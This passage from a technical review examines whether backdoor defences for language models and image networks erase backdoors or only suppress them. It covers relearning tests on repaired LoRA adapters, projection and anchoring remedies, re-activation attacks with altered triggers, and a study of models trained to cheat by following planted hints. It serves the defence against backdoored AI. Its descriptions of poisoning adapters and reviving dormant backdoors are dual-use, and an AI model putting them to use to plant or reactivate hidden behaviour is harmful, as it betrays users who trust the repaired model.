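| Overwriting | 100 clean examples, the trigger | 29% / 30% | no loss of capability; 6.0 / 3.4 points more harmful answers | about 60 training steps |
| CROW | 100 clean examples | 5% / 63% | 14.8% / 4.5% of capability | 60 steps, with extra runs of the model in each |
| BD-VAX | several hundred clean examples, a guess at the behaviour | 38% / 28% | no loss of capability; 6.5 / 1.4 points more harmful answers | 12 training runs and a repair |
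| NEEDLE | the trigger, ordinary and harmful prompts | 2% / 5% | 0.5% / 0.7% of capability | no training; edits to 23 layers |
| Fine-pruning* | 200 clean examples | 46%, from 82% | 0.4 points on MT-Bench relative to fine-tuning, for another backdoor | pruning and one training run |
| RoRA* | clean training data for the task | 9% on SST-2 | 0.7 points of accuracy relative to LoRA | 6% to 17% more time per step than LoRA |
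| FT-SAM* | clean, labelled images | 2% on CIFAR-10, 34% on GTSRB | 0.9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 | two gradients per step |
| NAD* | 2,500 clean, labelled images | 7%, from 99% | 2.7 points of accuracy | two training runs |
| Head alignment* | 1,000 clean examples, a triggered input | 15%, from 97% | 2.7 points on GSM8K | scoring the heads, then two stages of training |
| MB-Defense* | control of instruction tuning, 128 clean examples | 1%, from 77% | 5 points fewer good answers than fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B | instruction tuning and a repair |

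## Whether the backdoor is erased or only suppressed

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero can mean that the model no longer associates the trigger with the attacker's intended behaviour. It can also mean that most of the association is still in the weights, and the repair has only cut a connection that the trigger needs to affect the output. In either case, the model behaves normally in any test that leaves the weights and the trigger unchanged.

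Testers can distinguish erasure from suppression by measuring how quickly the repaired model relearns the backdoor. They train it briefly on a few examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's answer, and give the same training to a model that never had the backdoor. If the repaired model learns much faster, the repair has probably left part of the backdoor in place.

### Five poisoned examples

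In November 2026, *Suppression Is Not Erasure* applied this test to repairs of LoRA adapters. The researchers planted a backdoor in an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones whose answers contained a harmful shell command. After each repair, they merged the adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table gives the ASR on 12 new prompts, so each prompt changes the ASR by 8.3 percentage points.

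| Starting model | ASR before | After one pass | After two passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided projection | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| LoRA-Patch, as reproduced | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.235 |
| NEEDLE, as reproduced | 58.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.080 |
| Li and Kim's two-sided projection, two versions | 0% | 91.7% and 97.2% | 100% | 0.480 and 0.685 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
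| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

The loss measures the model's error in predicting the attacker's answers. If it is averaged per token, a loss of 0.399 corresponds to a typical probability of about 67% for each token of those answers, and 2.270 to about 10%. The repaired model therefore learned the attacker's text far more easily than the clean model did.

The clean base model is the essential control. Two passes over the same five examples were enough to plant the backdoor in it, so an ASR of 100% after two passes can't be used to tell whether a repair left any of the backdoor behind. The models differ only after the first pass, and how much they differ depends on the backdoor. When the attacker's answer was a phishing text in Chinese, the clean model already reached 25% after one pass, compared with 100% for the repaired one.

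The test also gave the right result when the backdoor was certainly gone. Setting the adapter's B matrix to zero, which switches the adapter off, produced a first-pass loss of 2.266 and an ASR of 0%, nearly the same as the clean model's.

The results for NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch are less informative because both reproductions differ from the originals. The adapted NEEDLE had not suppressed the backdoor to begin with, and the original LoRA-Patch never edits the adapter's weights, so there is no reason to expect it to erase the backdoor.

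Most of the relearning results come from the 0.5B model. The backdoor also returned fully after one pass in the 1.5B and 3B models when the repair was one-sided. The researchers also tested projection on a 7B model, but the relearning evidence comes from the smaller models.

### Why a one-sided projection leaves a way back

In a LoRA adapter's update BA, matrix A reads the hidden state and B writes the result back. A one-sided projection removes the backdoor's direction from B but leaves A unchanged, so A still responds to the trigger.

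Let a be the strength of A's response and b the strength with which B turns that response into the attacker's answer. The backdoor's effect is b × a, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. Suppose the projection has set b to zero, a is still 2, and one training step adds 0.1 × a to b. This raises b to 0.2 and the effect to 0.4. If a had been 0.02, the same step would have produced an effect of 0.00004, which is 10,000 times smaller.

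In the first training step after a one-sided projection, the erased direction received on average 3.5% of the squared gradient in each module, about 31 times the share a random direction would get. That fits the argument, though the comparison doesn't include the gradient in a clean adapter.

This explanation applies to someone who continues to train the same adapter. It can't explain the table, because merging had already combined A and B into a single update. There, the head start came from what the projection had failed to remove. Taking out one direction left 58% of the difference that the trigger made to the adapter's output. The researchers then removed up to six directions from each side, one pair at a time:

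| Directions removed from each side | Trigger difference remaining | ASR after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% |
| 4 | 23% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12% | 0% |

This steady decline is the best evidence that the remnant causes the fast relearning. Two further controls rule out the size of the update as the cause. Adding random noise that more than doubled the size of the poisoned update did not slow relearning. Rotating the update randomly, which kept its size but scrambled its directions, removed the head start entirely.

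### Two-sided erasure and benign anchoring

The proposed remedy removes six directions from both A and B in one step, without training. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three runs, the ASR was 0% after one pass. After two passes it was 100%, the same as in the clean model. No method that only subtracts from the adapter can be expected to do better.

But removing six of the adapter's eight directions leaves little of its benefit. Perplexity on ordinary answers was 24.11, barely better than with no adapter, so a user who trusts the base model could delete the whole adapter and lose almost nothing more.

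Benign anchoring fills the six empty places with directions from a trusted adapter, after removing any overlap with the two remaining directions. Perplexity fell to 6.54, and the attack success rate after two passes fell to 25% on the 12 prompts. In the larger test the attack success rate was 43.3%, about the same as the 42.0% for an adapter trained only on clean examples. Clean training on 1,000 examples also gave a lower perplexity, 6.12. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the trusted adapter, and a defender who has one may not need the suspect adapter.

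The trusted adapter slows relearning because it already raises the probability of ordinary answers to similar prompts, so the attacker's answers start out less likely. When the researchers randomly rotated the adapter's output directions without changing its size, the attack success rate after two passes returned to 100%.

The protection is also temporary and varies by trigger. The ASR reached 100% by the third pass in every case, and after the second pass for triggers based on sentence structure or on a combination of two clauses, despite the anchoring. In a different model, InternLM2.5-1.8B, the backdoor returned fully after one pass when two-sided erasure was used without anchoring.

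### Earlier evidence from image models

Two studies in 2024 had already raised the same doubt about image models. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of a backdoor remains inside a repaired network. They select the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network and compare their activations on triggered images across networks. If S(repaired) and S(clean) are the similarities of the repaired and clean networks to the backdoored one, their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

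[ S(repaired) − S(clean) ] / [ 1 − S(clean) ]

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. If S(repaired) is 0.8 and S(clean) is 0.2 in some layer, that layer contributes 0.75. The coefficient often stayed high even when the attack success rate was close to zero. A defender can't normally calculate it, since it requires the trigger and a clean network.

To see whether the remnant could still do harm, Zhu and colleagues kept the repaired weights fixed and searched for small changes to the original trigger that would reactivate the backdoor. The table shows mean ASRs over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. FST and SAU, like NAD and FT-SAM, repair the network by further training.

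| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, attacker can read the weights | Altered trigger, attacker can only query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |

These figures overstate what remains of the backdoors, because the method also works against clean networks. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, when the attacker could read the weights, it succeeded on 85.00% of images against clean networks and 93.92% against repaired ones. The gap was larger on Tiny ImageNet, with 39.76% against clean networks and 71.04% against repaired ones. Repaired networks were more vulnerable, but most of the success on CIFAR-10 did not depend on a backdoor.

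Zhu and colleagues suggest that future defences should lower the coefficient as well as the ASR. They also tried adding random noise to each query, but this badly reduced accuracy when the noise was strong enough to disrupt the attack.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled relearning test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They briefly retrained repaired networks on a small set of images, a few of them poisoned. On average, the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) returned to about 82% after a pruning defence and 85% after FST, while a clean network's ASR stayed low. ASR also stayed low after overwriting with the real trigger, rising only from a mean of 1.34% to 2.22% in one set of tests. As far as this test can detect, then, a defender who knows the trigger can erase the backdoor.

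To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) W₀ + t W₁

With most repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of its mixture with the repaired one. With overwriting, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored network's share passed about 80%. Most repairs had apparently stopped as soon as the ASR was low, at a point where a little training could undo them.

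The proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the weights further from those of the backdoored network. Each step temporarily moves the weights back towards the backdoored network, computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. The training data includes reconstructed triggers because the real trigger is unknown. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 2.24% after the repair and 4.55% after retraining, and accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 73.10% to 68.23%, and the ASR after retraining was 7.48%.

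Min, Qin and colleagues also raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points by altering triggered images, without changing the weights. They designed the alterations not to work on the overwritten network, and the alterations had little effect on clean networks. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that part of the backdoor remains than if the alterations had also fooled clean networks.

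### What head alignment would and would not prevent

Head alignment has not been tested in a comparable way. Jin and colleagues report the ASR after their own clean fine-tuning, but not how quickly the repaired model relearns the backdoor from poisoned examples. NAD's results are a reason for caution, although they come from image networks.

The low learning rate for suspicious heads limits how far they can drift back towards their old attention patterns, but only while the defender restores ordinary performance.

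The low learning rate applies only during the defender's repair. The next person to train the model will choose their own rate, and may use the same one for every head or attach a new LoRA adapter. Even during the repair, the safe heads learn much faster, so if the clean examples included a few poisoned ones, those heads could learn to carry the trigger's signal. The low rate also removes nothing from the MLP layers, where other experiments have found much of the backdoor. If the link is still there, a little training on poisoned examples might only need to restore the route to it. A relearning test with an unpoisoned control could check this prediction, which is based on how the method works.

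To test durability, Yang and colleagues took models repaired with OrthoPurify, an alignment defence, or with competing methods, and retrained them on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. As few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate after the competing repairs, while the rate rose substantially more slowly after OrthoPurify. The comparison does not include a clean model, so it shows that OrthoPurify left less of the backdoor than the other repairs did, but not that it erased the backdoor completely.

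### When a dormant backdoor matters

A remnant matters most if someone will train the repaired model again on unchecked data, such as web text or user conversations. The added risk is narrower than an ASR of 100% suggests, because five poisoned examples also planted a backdoor in a clean model within two passes. Anyone training on such data has to look for poison anyway. The remnant adds risk when the poison is too scarce, or the training too short, to plant a new backdoor.

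Further training on harmless data may also weaken a repair. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint to a wrong answer, then trained them to ignore the hint. In GPT-OSS-20B, the hint changed 5.9% of correct answers to the planted wrong one after this repair, and 11.1% after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The increase was much smaller in Qwen3-4B, from 3.9% to 4.5%. Part of the increase in GPT-OSS-20B may be a return to its original behavior, since the hint had changed 26.1% of its correct answers before it was trained to cheat.

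He and colleagues got a more durable result with reinforcement learning that trains the model to recover from partly written bad answers. The rate in GPT-OSS-20B rose only from 2.0% to 4.1% after the unrelated training. When they instead trained on 2,000 of the original cheating examples, the rate reached 21.8%, compared with 35.5% after the ordinary repair.

If the weights will never change again, the model cannot relearn the backdoor, and suppression may be enough for as long as the repair stays in place. However, an altered trigger could still activate the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats this as an open problem for repaired models, even when the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. In tests on traffic signs, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that its repair kept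 the success rate of such an attack below 50% in only half of the scenarios. An attacker has less room to alter a trigger in text, where changing even one token is visible, but a defender can still test paraphrases and near variants of a known trigger before deployment.
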